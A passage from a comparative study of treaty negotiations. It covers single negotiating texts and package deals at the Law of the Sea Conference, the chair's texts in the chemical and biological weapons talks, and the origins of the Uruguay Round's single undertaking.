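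Amerasinghe used this freedom in drafting the part on disputes. Some states wanted every case to go to the International Court of Justice, while others preferred arbitration or a new tribunal for the sea. His text let each state choose one of the three when it ratified, and anyone who sued that state had to use the forum it had chosen. According to the lawyers' report, a vast majority of delegations could accept this.

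### Engo's changes and the 1978 rule

The chair of the seabed committee, Paul Engo of Cameroon, used the same freedom differently, extensively rewriting a draft by Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka before it went into the 1975 text. Pinto, who had led the committee's working group, had tried to write a compromise between developing and industrial countries. According to the lawyers' report, Engo's version leaned much further towards the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries, and was essentially that group's negotiating position.

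The dispute was about who would mine the seabed. The developing countries wanted an international Authority to control it and to mine it through its own company, the Enterprise. The industrial countries wanted secure access for their companies and feared that the Authority would become a cartel like OPEC. Engo's draft therefore began the talks near one side's ideal. In the bargaining experiments with students, early bias did no lasting harm if later drafts corrected it.

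In 1977, after Jens Evensen of Norway had led long talks on how mining would work, Engo again made his own changes to the seabed part before it went into the composite text. According to Amerasinghe's *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (United Nations, 1977), these included stronger passages on transferring mining technology to the Authority and a new proposal for what would happen if a later review of the system ended without agreement. Engo said he meant the changes to overcome basic difficulties. Amerasinghe stressed that each chair bore full responsibility for his own part. Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation, called the seabed part fundamentally unacceptable.

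The conference responded in April 1978 with new rules, set out in document A/CONF.62/62. Changes to the text had to come out of negotiations, and no chair could introduce one alone. The conference's leaders had to revise the text as a group, known as the Collegium, and could accept a change only if it had widespread and substantial support in plenary and improved the prospects for consensus.

This rule took away the power that Engo had used. It also protected whatever was already in the text, including his own changes, because a delegation now needed broad support to remove a provision, even one that might never have had broad support itself. Amerasinghe had promised a year earlier that the composite text would not have the status that the International Law Commission's draft had in 1958, when the draft stood unless the conference voted it down, but the 1978 rule gave the composite text much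 of that status.

The conference also set up seven negotiating groups for the hardest remaining issues. *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Oxman, 1979) lists three on seabed mining and four on fishing rights for landlocked countries, fishing disputes, the outer edge of the continental shelf and boundaries between neighbours. Each group had a core of the countries most concerned, but any delegation could attend.

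### How Koh's group settled the price of mining

Koh chaired the group on finance, which had to decide what a mining company would pay the Authority. *Financial Arrangements* (Pal, 1979) divides the problem into three questions: what kinds of payment, when, and how much. Koh thought it close to impossible to negotiate among 164 states, but the conference opposed creating smaller groups, so he used informal, private ones. He began with about 140 delegations, moved to an expert group of about 30, and finished with four countries: Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan for the Group of 77, and the United States.

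Four delegations could not bind the other 160, so their terms still had to satisfy the larger groups. Holding the private talks last probably helped, because everyone had already heard the arguments. The Group of 77 also had three of its own members in the final talks. The leaders who wrote the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 went through a much shorter process, and several countries refused to accept the result.

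The first choice was between a charge on production and a share of profits. Suppose a mine sells $500 million of metal a year and has costs of $480 million in a bad year and $300 million in a good one. A 5% charge on production takes $25 million in either year, which turns the bad year's profit of $20 million into a loss. A 30% share of profits takes $6 million in the bad year and $60 million in the good one. The charge gives the Authority early and predictable income, while the share suits the company and brings the Authority more when mining does well. But a share requires somebody to check the company's accounts, and Amerasinghe pointed out in his memorandum that the Authority would lack a government's usual powers over a foreign firm.

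Koh's proposal of September 1978 let the company choose between a production charge alone and a smaller charge combined with a share of profits. The company would also pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year until production began. The profit share would start at 40% and rise to 80%, but it applied only to profits from mining, not processing. The proposal set mining profits at 40% of the total, so the Authority would take between 16% and 32% of the whole project's profits. The increases would come later if the company had not yet recovered its initial costs.

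Nobody had run a commercial seabed mine, so every figure in this debate was a forecast, and each side distrusted the other's. In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a computer model of what such a mine would cost and earn. Delegates could use such a model to see how a proposed payment would affect a company's returns under different assumptions. Koh cited it when he explained his proposals.

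Daniel Nyhart, who led the team, later wrote that the model helped bring consensus in the talks (Nyhart and Samarasan, *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, 1987). He was judging his own work, but Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, gives a plausible reason it might have helped. A delegate who changes position because of an independent calculation has not conceded anything to an opponent. Sebenius also warns that a model may be of little use when the parties' basic values conflict. That fits the seabed talks fairly well, since the model could help with the price of a contract but not with whether private companies should have contracts at all.

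Different forecasts can help parties reach a deal. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius's study of the finance terms considers how the parties differed in their probability estimates and risk aversion. Suppose that developing countries think a mining boom has a 50% chance and a company thinks the chance is 10%. By their own estimates, the company's promise to pay an extra $100 million in a boom is worth $50 million to the countries and costs the company only $10 million. Payments that rise with profits use this difference.

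### Passage, coastal rights and the seabed

The finance terms were part of a much larger bargain. Naval powers wanted their ships and aircraft to pass freely through straits that a twelve-mile territorial sea would otherwise close off. Coastal states wanted control of the fish and minerals up to 200 miles from shore, in what the treaty calls the exclusive economic zone. The developing countries as a group wanted the seabed Authority. Each of these demands would have met strong opposition as a separate treaty. Linking them meant that each side stood to lose what it wanted if the other demands failed.

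| Group | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal states | A 12-mile territorial sea and a 200-mile economic zone | Free navigation for others in the zone and passage through straits |
| Naval and shipping powers | Passage through straits and free navigation in the zones | Wider coastal claims |
| Group of 77 | An international Authority with its own mining company | Mining by other countries' companies alongside it |
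| States with broad continental shelves | Rights to the shelf beyond 200 miles | Payments on what they extract there |
| Landlocked states | Transit to the sea and some access to neighbours' surplus fish | Coastal control of former high-seas fishing grounds |
| Countries that mine nickel on land | A limit on seabed production | Some competition from the seabed |

The overall package was made up of smaller trades. Some countries insisted that no continental shelf should extend beyond 200 miles, while states with broad shelves would accept the package only if it recognised their claim to the shelf beyond that limit. Aguilar (1976) recorded in *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee* that the broad-shelf states suggested sharing the revenue as a possible route to compromise. He agreed that recognising their claim was one of the main parts of the package. Under the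 final treaty, a coastal state keeps the outer shelf but makes payments that start in the sixth year of production at a site and rise to 7% of the value of production there.

The limit on nickel was a deal mainly between the United States, a consumer, and Canada, a producer. In the 1978 version that Oxman reports, seabed mines could supply all of the growth in world consumption over the five years before seabed production began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If consumption grew by 100,000 tonnes in the first period and by 200,000 in the second, seabed mines could produce 220,000 tonnes a year.

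Alliances often included both rich and poor countries, as the coastal and landlocked groups did. Beesley remembers these two groups calling out their numbers to press each other to negotiate, by showing that each had a blocking third, enough to defeat any proposal that needed two-thirds. Some governments took time to work out their interests. Singapore's delegation had instructions to join the coastal group until someone pointed out that it belonged with the countries that had little or no coastline to gain from.

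The package was weaker than it first appeared, because coastal states could secure their main gain without waiting for the treaty, and many did. The European Community agreed on 200-mile fishing zones from 1 January 1977, five years before the conference ended. The Group of 77 could not do the same, because its gain depended on the Authority, which needed money, technology and recognition from the industrial countries.

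The United States was also preparing an alternative to the treaty's mining system. In July 1978 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 80 for a bill to license American seabed miners, and a similar measure became law in 1980. Buzan thought the law did not seriously disturb the talks, though it might have earlier in the 1970s. By the summer of 1980 the conference had a nearly complete draft convention, and many delegates expected to finish the following year.

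### The American objections and the vote

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration announced a review of the draft just before the next session. In 1982 the administration returned with six principles and a list of amendments to the seabed part, which Beesley puts at 66 pages. The Group of 77 was reluctant to use the list even as a basis for negotiation. In the group's view, the United States was asking to reopen terms that earlier US delegations had helped to write.

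Both sides then made concessions, but not enough to reach agreement. The Americans withdrew their first list and submitted a shorter one, which they explained at the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982). They no longer demanded an end to production limits, but they wanted guaranteed seats on the Authority's governing Council for the main industrial countries and a voting system that let affected groups of states block certain decisions. Their most understandable objection was to a clause under which a conference would review the mining system after some years and could adopt amendments that bound states that had not ratified them. The American delegate asked why states should take such care to get each other's consent now if two-thirds of them could later change the system without it.

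A group of smaller industrial countries, including Canada, Norway and Australia, proposed a compromise that removed this clause and gave the United States a Council seat. According to Beesley, the drafters worked as individuals with an interest in finishing the negotiations, and he still believed afterwards that they had come very close to success.

The conference used the procedure from 1974 for the first time. Delegations had submitted 30 sets of amendments. Koh, who had become president after Amerasinghe died, postponed voting for eight days and tested the proposals against the 1978 rule. He found widespread support for a few of them, but not for any of the American ones. On 23 April the conference decided that it had exhausted its efforts to reach general agreement. Three days later Koh asked sponsors to withdraw their amendments, and the United Nations' *175th Plenary meeting* (1982)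 shows one delegation after another agreeing not to press for a vote, often on condition that others did the same.

On the last day, 30 April, the Group of 77 said that it would accept the latest proposals, some of which went further than it liked, if the conference adopted the treaty by consensus. Koh then read out a letter in which the American delegation asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) records his regret that the United States and others had not taken the smaller countries' compromise seriously a few weeks earlier. The Group of 77 had made its concessions to secure a consensus that included the United States, and the request for a vote meant that there would be no such consensus.

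The conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it for different reasons. Israel objected to a resolution on national liberation movements, and Turkey wanted to delete the ban on reservations. The abstentions mattered at least as much, since they included the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany. France and Japan voted in favour. In December, 117 states signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but most of the countries whose companies might mine the seabed had not yet accepted its rules.

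### The rewriting of the seabed part

By November 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries. It would therefore take effect a year later, with few members able to pay for the Authority. Metal prices had also been lower than would-be miners had hoped, and the collapse of communism had weakened the case for a state-run mining company. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that was described as "implementing" Part XI, the seabed part, but replaced much of it. Where the two conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails.

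| Issue | What the United States sought in April 1982 | What the 1994 agreement did |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes to the mining system | No amendment without ratification by every party | Dropped the special amendment clause |
| Limits on production | Permission to exceed the limit slightly for a time | Abolished the limit |
| Council seats | Guaranteed seats for major contributors | Reserved a seat for the country with the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |
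| Council votes | A power for groups of states to block some decisions | Let each of four groups of members block decisions of substance |

The industrial countries got more on production than the Americans had asked for. The agreement also ended the duties to sell technology to the Enterprise and to pay for its first mine. It removed most of the payment terms that Koh's group had worked out with the help of the MIT model, so no mining company ever paid the Authority under them. Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Russia joined the Convention within about three years, and by November 2014 it had 166 parties.

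The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted to approve the treaty, and as of 2026 the country is not a party. Since 1983 it has accepted the rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It therefore has most of what it wanted from the package without accepting the seabed Authority. Parties to the treaty dispute that a state can choose among its rules in this way, but they have found no way to make the United States give up the benefits.

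The American position on mining has hardened. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law. e-mc2.gr's *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals* reports that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit within days, and quotes a legal adviser who said Congress had passed the law as a temporary measure. A month before the order, the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Reis de Carvalho, had warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025).

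The Authority has still not finished its regulations for commercial seabed mining, the industry that caused the conference's worst dispute more than forty years ago. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that talks on the regulations were continuing in March 2026, while some countries and companies were ready to start mining.

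### Was it a mistake to negotiate everything at once?

In 1977 Miles called it "a major error" to negotiate the entire law of the sea at once. He blamed a cumbersome decision system in which delegates kept postponing difficult choices until the problems had multiplied. He also thought coastal states had taken control of the Group of 77, so the revised text neglected landlocked countries, countries with distant-water fishing fleets, and the maritime powers' interest in research. He predicted that the conference would probably fail, that a number of the neglected states would not sign soon, and that no universal solution would emerge. Buzan reports that Miles argued against ever trying anything similar again.

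Beesley called the conference a smashing success. He argued that decisions by simple majority do not last, and that a package deal forced states to deal with each other's problems. He thought the conference did well where rich and poor countries worked as partners, and less well on the seabed, where they were opponents. He said that well over 97 or 98% of the articles were negotiated by consensus.

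That percentage makes the conference look more successful than it was. The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes Part XI as the largest part of the Convention and the hardest to negotiate, and it contains 59 of the 320 articles, or about 18%. Delegates agreed on many of those 59, but whether the United States and several of its allies would join depended on the few they could not agree on. Beesley also had reason to be pleased, because Canada has an enormous coastline and gained a great deal from the new zones.

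Miles was wrong about the main outcome. The conference produced a treaty that most states have joined and most others largely follow, including on the width of the territorial sea, which two earlier conferences had failed to settle. He was partly right about who would stay out. Several advanced maritime states held back for more than a decade, but they objected to the seabed rules, not the fishing and research rules he had named. Governments also kept negotiating particular subjects separately, from the 1995 agreement on migratory fish stocks to the 2023 treaty on life in the high seas.

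His argument about the harm done by delay was stronger. Because every agreement depended on all the others, nobody wanted to declare any part finished, and Beesley complains that his drafting committee had to wait for years and then rush its work. The committee recommended between six and seven thousand changes of wording. The delay also meant that the treaty was still unfinished when an American election took place. A narrower conference might have settled passage and fishing by the late 1970s and left seabed mining to a later one.

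Developing countries probably would not have accepted that order, because they would have had to give up their influence over the navigation rules before they knew what they would get on the seabed. But the package did not protect their seabed interests either. By 1994 the coastal zones and passage rights were already in use, so the Group of 77 could no longer threaten to withhold them when the industrial countries asked for new mining terms. Its many coastal members at least kept their 200-mile zones. The landlocked developing countries fared worst, since they had no zones and had been counting on a strong Authority to share the wealth of the seabed.

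## Chemical and biological weapons: two rolling texts, one treaty

The diplomats who negotiated the ban on chemical weapons worked in a body that decides everything by consensus, so unlike the Law of the Sea Conference, they could not vote as a last resort. They still finished a treaty in 1992. A few years later, another group of diplomats used much the same method to negotiate inspection rules for the older ban on biological weapons. In both negotiations, delegates built up a rolling text over several years, and the chair then replaced its disputed passages with compromises. The biological talks collapsed less than four months after the chair issued his text.

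### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, negotiates arms control treaties for the whole world but has a limited membership. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 40 members, made up of the five recognised nuclear powers and 35 other states. All except China belonged to a Western, a Socialist or a neutral and non-aligned group.

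Members applied the consensus rule to procedural decisions as well as treaty texts. In 1989 an Arab member vetoed Israel's request to take part in the committee on chemical weapons, and Iraq was admitted only when Iran stopped objecting. The committee's mandate was to work out a complete treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete that phrase because they thought it showed a lack of commitment, but the United States refused and gave no public reason. The consensus rule later stopped the Conference from adopting the nuclear test ban.

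### The chemical rolling text from 1984

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. In 1972 governments closed this gap for biological weapons with a short convention that had no inspection system and took less than three years to negotiate. Some Western governments would not accept such a simple ban on chemical weapons, which armies had used repeatedly and valued more than biological ones. These governments wanted intrusive inspections, which gave negotiators many more issues to settle.

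In April 1984 US Vice President George H.W. Bush presented a draft treaty. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it still became the basis of the rolling text. That year UN investigators confirmed that mustard gas had been used in the Iran-Iraq War.

The committee updated the rolling text at the end of each session. A new provision often began as an informal paper in a working group. The committee could then put it in Appendix II of its annual report, which held material for further work, and later move it to Appendix I, the draft convention. Delegates used footnotes, besides the usual brackets, to record reservations. Even the report needed consensus, so it was useful that a government could let work on an idea continue in Appendix II without giving the idea a place in the treaty.

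This system preserved agreement well, but it never forced anyone to choose. By early 1992 the text ran to at least 220 pages, and 20% of it was still in brackets or footnotes, according to McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*. Some delegates would have given way on one issue in return for a concession on another, but such trades were hard to complete because the committee discussed each open issue separately.

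The American position changed before the procedure did. On 13 May 1991 Bush, by then president, announced that the United States would give up chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, once the treaty took effect. The promise about retaliation mattered because a country that plans to retaliate with chemical weapons has to keep some. In the same statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he committed the country to destroying all its stocks within ten years. He also wanted the Conference to set a target date and to meet continuously if necessary. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (1991) called the announcement a sharp policy shift meant to restart stalled talks. In December the General Assembly urged the Conference to finish in 1992.

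### Two complete drafts in 1992

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, presented a full draft treaty on 19 March 1992. Australian officials had kept all the language delegates had already agreed and written a compromise for every open point. They left some procedures to a commission that would meet after the treaty was signed. Australia said its draft was not an alternative to the rolling text, and 23 members of the Conference praised it. Evans suggested that Adolf von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the committee, use the break between sessions to turn it into a chair's text.

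This draft solved the problem of isolated issues, since each government could see in one document what it would gain and give up. McCormack thinks the talks would not have ended in 1992 without it. However, he was writing an article about Australian achievements, and the American change of policy and the General Assembly's deadline were also pushing delegates to finish.

Von Wagner issued his own text that June. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), he wrote that on most subjects he had only recorded what delegates had agreed or nearly agreed. Delegates still lacked consensus on four: inspections of ordinary chemical plants, some details of inspections prompted by suspected violations, export controls, and the lists of chemicals the treaty would cover. He wrote the solutions to these himself, relying heavily on colleagues he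 had asked to consult on particular problems. One colleague, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had worked out most of a deal on which states would sit on the treaty's Executive Council. Delegates had asked von Wagner for a draft and could recognise much of their own work in it, whereas Paul Engo had rewritten the seabed text on his own authority in 1975 and 1977.

### The bargain over inspections, stocks and trade

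Routine inspections cover plants that a government has declared, so they will not find a secret factory on an army base. To find such sites, the negotiators wanted challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. These inspections also let a rival look at military sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and delegations disagreed widely about how to limit this risk.

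| Question | What delegations wanted | Von Wagner's draft of June 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| How long can the inspected state prepare? | From a few hours to six months | Normally up to 48 hours, and at most 120 |
| What can inspectors see? | From nearly everything to, in exceptional cases, only a view from the air | Everything, except where the state is protecting unrelated secrets |
| Who can stop an inspection? | Some wanted no check beforehand, others wanted the Council to approve each request | Three-quarters of the Council, within 12 hours |
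| Can the accusing state send an observer? | Some wanted this as a right, others rejected it | Only if both states agree |

The rule on stopping an inspection shows how much a voting formula can matter. In the June draft the Council had 40 members. One group wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of them, which would have let 14 members block one by withholding their votes. Von Wagner reversed the burden, so that an inspection would go ahead unless 30 members voted against it. They could do so only if they found the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

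For confidential sites, the draft used a procedure called managed access. At an air base, for example, the state might cover the instruments of a new aircraft before the inspectors came in. But even in exceptional cases it had to let at least individual inspectors into certain parts of the site, and it had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was obeying the treaty. After an inspection, the Council would review the report and could act on it, but it would not issue a formal verdict, which some delegations feared others would misuse in public.

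Delegates had long agreed that every state would destroy its chemical weapons within ten years. Late in the talks, in February 1992, Russia's foreign minister told the Conference that his country could not guarantee this and would find it very difficult to ratify the treaty. Russia had one of the two largest stocks, so a treaty without it would have been much less useful. Von Wagner kept the ten-year limit but let states begin later and destroy more in the final years. A state that still could not finish in time had to apply for an extension within nine years of the treaty taking effect. The parties would decide together whether to grant it and could attach conditions.

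He also let states convert some weapons plants to civilian use, as Russia wanted, under strict inspection. The states that owned the weapons would pay for inspectors to watch their destruction. But if two of these states inspected each other under their own agreement, as Russia and the United States planned to, the treaty's inspectors could do less and all parties would share the cost.

Trade in chemicals divided delegations differently. After reports that Iraq had bought ingredients for its weapons from Western companies, exporting countries had formed the Australia Group to coordinate controls on such sales. Some delegations wanted these controls lifted for states that joined the treaty, while others insisted on their sovereign right to decide what they exported. Von Wagner's draft forbade restrictions among parties that were "inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the treaty. He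 said this purpose included both preventing chemical warfare and promoting free trade, so exporters could cite the first aim to defend their controls and importers could cite the second to oppose them. This was constructive ambiguity, though von Wagner also planned to reduce it. He expected export controls to lose their justification as inspections built confidence that nobody was making weapons.

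He also postponed part of the dispute over industry. Governments would declare ordinary plants that made more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals, with a lower threshold for riskier ones. Inspections of these plants would start only in the treaty's fourth year, unless the parties decided otherwise in the third.

Von Wagner told delegates to judge these provisions together, because "their real significance flows from their entirety". After another revision in August, the Conference agreed on the treaty on 3 September 1992, as IELR's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992) reported. Representatives of 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) calls it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

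### The biological protocol

During the chemical talks, some delegations wanted to keep botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce, on one of the treaty's lists because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to watch for it. Von Wagner took the toxin off the list, but the parties to the biological convention soon took up its general lack of inspectors. Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the parties agreed on a mandate for a new protocol in 1994 and negotiated from 1995 in the Ad Hoc Group.

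The group had a rolling text by 1997 and, like the chemical committee, appointed "friends of the chair" to work on particular issues. By 2001 the text had reached 343 pages and was full of brackets. Tóth, who now chaired the talks, spent months consulting delegations in private. On 30 March 2001 he issued a "composite text" that took most of its content from the rolling text and proposed a solution to every outstanding issue. The Arms Control Association says the composite text was 210 pages long.

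The protocol had three main tools. Governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them to encourage honest declarations, and a state could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation. States would also receive help with peaceful biology. Rissanen (2001) reports in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that the next session ended in May with applause and some sense of accomplishment.

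The final session before the group's deadline opened on 23 July. About 55 states took part, and in the first two days speakers for more than 50 of them supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. On the third day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it "even with changes". Countries were then completing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without the Americans, but the other states in the group decided not to "do a Kyoto" (Rissanen, 2001, *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*). The Acronym Institute (2001) reported that the group could not even agree on its final report.

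### The American objections and the replies

Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch countries that cheated. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities. Almost any sizeable laboratory could be used for weapons work. Governments would declare only some of these facilities and inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones, so he thought the chance of finding a weapons programme was negligible. Most visits would also be in countries with large biological industries, and he considered those countries the least likely to be making weapons.

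He also thought the visits would expose secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and a full account of it could show an attacker where its defences were weak. Companies could lose secrets too, because a factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal why it is efficient. If a company hid things from the visitors, as the protocol would allow, a competitor or a hostile government might treat this as evidence of guilt.

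Export controls caused a third dispute. Mahley complained that some delegations treated a disarmament agreement as a trade agreement, and he quoted a demand made that same week that states dissolve their separate export control groups once the protocol took effect. Von Wagner's formula had let each side claim some support for its position, and both sides continued the argument in the biological talks.

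Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that inspections were only one part of a "web of deterrence", along with controls on dangerous germs, defences against attack, and the threat of retaliation. A government considering a weapons programme would face all of these at once, so the protocol could be useful without catching every cheat, as long as it made cheating riskier. They also argued that several American concerns had no basis in Tóth's text, and noted that the United States had joined its NATO allies in calling for the protocol as recently as December 2000. Of more than 450 working papers in the talks, they counted 16 from the United States and 78 from South Africa. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, writing for the Arms Control Association shortly before Mahley's speech, had warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake".

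Mahley argued for the United States that inspectors would see too little and also too much, and in biology both can be true. A visit to an honest company might reveal its production methods, while a visit to a dishonest laboratory might find only clean equipment. His argument was weaker when he judged the protocol by whether it would expose a hidden programme. The alternative was no inspections at all, so even a slightly better chance of catching cheats might have had some value. Whether that justified the risk to secrets depended largely on how well Tóth's safeguards would have worked, and nobody ever tested them. The count of working papers is weak evidence, because a delegation can object often without submitting many proposals.

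### Why only one became a treaty

The end of the Cold War helped the chemical talks. In 1992 Russian and American officials worked together on the schedule for destroying stocks, which would have been hard to imagine in 1984, when Moscow dismissed the American draft. But the biological talks took place entirely after the Cold War, so its end cannot explain why they failed. A lack of skill on Tóth's part is also an unlikely explanation, because he had already handled one of the most controversial issues in the chemical negotiations and nearly every state was willing to work from his text.

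A more convincing explanation is that inspectors can check for chemical weapons more easily than for biological ones. Only a limited number of factories make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they have recognisable equipment because these substances are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself, whereas an undeclared biology laboratory may be entirely ordinary. Still, the chemical negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with ordinary chemical plants, which they handled by accepting modest checks and postponing the inspections.

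Chemical companies also helped. In September 1989 Australia hosted governments and industry representatives from 66 states in Canberra, where the companies promised to cooperate with a treaty. McCormack reports that they stayed in close contact with the negotiators afterwards. In 2001, by contrast, the American government cited the danger to companies as a reason to reject inspections. Industry support was probably not an independent cause, though, because companies are more likely to accept inspections that reveal little about their business.

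Tóth's timing was worse than von Wagner's. Von Wagner wrote his text after delegates had settled about four-fifths of the treaty and the United States had made its main concessions. Tóth issued his text ten weeks after George W. Bush became president, while the new administration was reviewing its policy. Twenty years earlier, Ronald Reagan's review had disrupted the Law of the Sea Conference in the same way. An earlier composite text would have gone to President Bill Clinton, who told the UN in 1996 that the group should aim to finish by 1998. But Mahley said American negotiators had raised the same objections since 1995, so Clinton's officials might have rejected the text too, or the Senate might have refused to approve it.

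The commitment of the major powers seems to be the main reason the chemical talks succeeded and the biological talks failed. Russia's problem in 1992 was specific, and von Wagner could solve it with a slower schedule because Russia wanted a treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the whole approach, so Tóth could not solve the problem by redrafting. The United States also had less to lose from failure in 2001. Without the chemical treaty, any country could legally have kept its stocks, whereas the ban on biological weapons stayed in force without the protocol, and the Americans lost only an inspection system that they considered useless.

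The United States said it refused the biological weapons text because biology is hard to inspect, so the effects of commitment and ease of inspection are hard to separate. Even if the American government had been more willing, states would have had more to negotiate, because some still wanted to end export controls and remove protections for commercial secrets.

### The biological talks since 2022

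Governments did not put verification back on the agenda for two decades. In 2022 a review conference of the biological convention created a working group, now chaired by Frederico Meyer of Brazil, that also decides by consensus. Its aims are more modest than those of 2001. It is preparing a report that would set up one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation, and would refer verification to a further group for discussion.

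The rolling text returned in August 2025. CBW Events reported that Meyer called it a tool, not an outcome. He has since colour-coded it, as *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes. Green marks wording that delegates have formally agreed, and yellow marks wording agreed only in informal meetings. Plain text is still open, and brackets show individual proposals. Readers can see how firm each agreement is, which ordinary brackets do not show. Even green text is provisional until the group accepts the whole report.

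The yellow text was less settled than it looked. When the group met in August 2026, one delegation objected to turning the first yellow paragraph green, and others then objected to more. Meyer asked why they had agreed in private to wording they would not accept in the hall. The small groups he later set up on the hardest subjects made some progress. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification. Importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge export refusals, and exporting countries to keep those decisions for themselves. Russia and Iran had also objected to parts of the report in recent sessions.

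By the end of that month, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The chemical negotiators had agreed only about 80% of their text before the chair's text, so the percentage is a poor guide to how close a group is to finishing. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last five working days of its mandate. A few individual delegates have wondered whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no article on technical cooperation to argue over.

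## Trade rounds as a single package: the Uruguay and Doha Rounds

Trade negotiators can exchange concessions on farm subsidies for concessions on patent rules. In the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, they put almost every subject of world trade into one agreement that each government had to accept in full. That agreement created the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members tried to repeat the approach in the Doha Round, which began in 2001 and was never finished.

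### From a menu to a package

Before the WTO, the main trade rules were in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose members negotiated new terms in long rounds. Under its most-favoured-nation rule, a member that cut a tariff for one member had to cut it for all. A government could therefore benefit from other countries' concessions while making few of its own. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s added ten separate agreements, and *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) notes that governments could choose which ones to join.

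The single undertaking is the all-or-nothing alternative. Ministers used the phrase in the declaration that launched the Uruguay Round in September 1986, but the origin of the idea is disputed. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, reports three explanations. The first is that the phrase was meant to overcome resistance from Brazil, India and their allies, who wanted to keep services out of the GATT talks. The second is that American negotiators turned to the idea only in 1990, to prevent another à la carte outcome. Congress had to approve trade deals as a single package, and the negotiators may have wanted other governments to face the same constraint. The third is that the idea dates from 1991, when negotiators planned one system for settling disputes and saw that the agreements it covered should also belong together.

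Each account may be partly right, because the meaning of "single undertaking" broadened over time. In the 1986 declaration, the phrase appeared in the part on goods, while services had a separate part. The declaration also let governments apply early agreements before the round ended. The phrase later came to mean that every government had to accept every agreement.

| Subject | Who pressed for it | What the final package did |
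|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | The United States and other farm exporters | Turned import quotas into tariffs and cut tariffs and subsidies |
| Textiles | Developing countries that exported clothing | Ended import quotas over ten years |
| Services | Mainly the United States | Set common rules and let each member list the sectors it would open |
| Intellectual property | The United States, the European Community and Japan | Required minimum protection, including 20-year patents |
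| Dispute settlement | Many governments, some of them worried about American sanctions | Stopped the losing side from blocking a ruling |

Many developing countries did not want the patent rules, but accepted them along with better market access for their clothing and crops. The dispute system kept the subjects linked after the signing, because a country that broke the patent rules could lose market access for its exported goods. Under the GATT, a ruling needed consensus, so the loser could veto it. Under the new system, a ruling stands unless there is a consensus to reject it, which would have to include the winner.

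### Two breakdowns and Dunkel's draft

Ministers met in Montreal in December 1988 to review progress. They agreed on 11 of the 15 subjects but not on farming, where the United States wanted to abolish all subsidies that distorted trade and the European Community refused. Latin American farm-exporting countries then withheld their consent to the 11 settled subjects. Officials found a vaguer farming goal that everyone could accept in April 1989. Governments put some early results into effect that year, including faster dispute procedures.

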